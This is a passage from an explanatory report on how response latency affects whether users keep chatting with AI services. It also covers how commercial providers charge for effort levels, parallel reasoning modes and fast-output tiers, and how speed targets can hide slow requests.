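Users of deployed products can leave if they dislike waiting. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of slow streaming on votes in the French arena, but they also checked whether visitors asked a second question. Longer answers take more time and may also leave users with less to ask, so the researchers compared each response with others of similar length from the same model. Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. An estimate based only on congestion at the model providers was similar but less precise.

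Most of the loss came from the slowest responses. When conversations were split into tenths by waiting time, the share of visitors who continued varied by less than half a percentage point across the fastest eight groups, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest group, with a median wait of 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest. This service would probably keep more users by speeding up its slowest responses than by shortening the typical wait.

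The pattern was different in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing their chats. The median reply took only 6 seconds. Across 4.4 million replies, users were 2.2 points less likely to send another message after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth. Most of that drop, 1.4 points, came between the fastest tenth and the next one. When Chen and colleagues used only delays caused by congestion, they found a clear effect for GPT-3.5 models but none for GPT-4-class models.

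Chai's users appear to have been far more sensitive to delay than the French site's users. One extra second shortened their conversations by 3%. On the French site, doubling a typical 20-second wait reduced second questions by about 6%, or roughly 0.3% per second. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a companion exchanging short messages plausibly needs to respond much faster than an assistant answering a question.

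A missing follow-up question is also ambiguous, because the user may have given up or got what they needed. Neither dataset records whether the response solved the problem.

### Paying for quality or for speed

Commercial services let customers trade quality for speed, and charge for both. The most common control is an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes five levels, from "low" to "max", that influence how many tokens a model uses on a request. Lower levels are faster and cheaper but somewhat less capable. At the top level, Claude Fable 5.2 is slower and costs more than at the level below, often for only a small gain. For chat with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends starting at "medium" or "low".

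Higher effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's visible replies, so most of the extra wait must come from thinking, much of it before the reply starts. Returns to effort diminish, as returns to more samples do in best-of-n, but the stated mechanism is more thinking rather than choosing among finished responses. Anthropic also warns in its consumer apps that higher effort uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner.

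Some products run several attempts. Google says Gemini Deep Think generates alternative solutions in parallel, then revises or combines them (InfoQ, 2025). Its long reasoning time makes Deep Think unsuitable for interactive chat. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a later version, offered to subscribers of Google's Ultra plan, as exploring several hypotheses at once. Combining solutions goes beyond best-of-n, and neither description mentions a reward model.

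OpenAI is vaguer about its "pro" mode. It says the mode performs "more model work" and returns a single final answer, and it advises developers to use it when quality matters more than latency. The extra work could be reranking, voting, merging several drafts or something else. The Decoder notes that an OpenAI paper gave average token counts for ordinary GPT-5.6 models, including about 33,200 for one model at its highest setting, but none for the pro versions. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare the gain in quality with the extra computation.

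OpenAI also offers a multi-agent mode in which one model divides a task among several subagents and combines their results. This can finish sooner than a single agent if the task splits into independent parts. Best-of-n can't save time this way because every sample repeats the whole task.

Benchmark results don't show how much the parallel attempts contribute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the different model version. The puzzles also have correct answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how often people would prefer Deep Think's responses.

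Customers can also pay for speed alone. Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times faster. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and twice as much for Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the mode improves output speed, not time to first token. A response that starts after 1 second and takes 10 more to write would therefore finish after 5 seconds at best, instead of 11. Hidden thinking also consists of output tokens, so the mode should shorten the wait for a reasoning model's first visible word too.

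OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises "predictably low latency" even at peak demand, and speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the service has no latency guarantee for GPT-6 Astra. If performance is degraded and a customer's traffic grows too quickly, some requests may fall back to standard speed, at the standard price. OpenAI has a separate "Ultrafast" tier for interactive applications.

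When a provider does publish a speed target, it may not cover the slowest requests. Microsoft lists a target of "99% > 100 Tokens Per Second" for GPT-5.5 under its priority service. According to a footnote, the calculation uses the median request in each five-minute period, so the target is not a 99th percentile over requests. Nearly half of the requests in every period could be slower than 100 tokens per second without the service missing its target.
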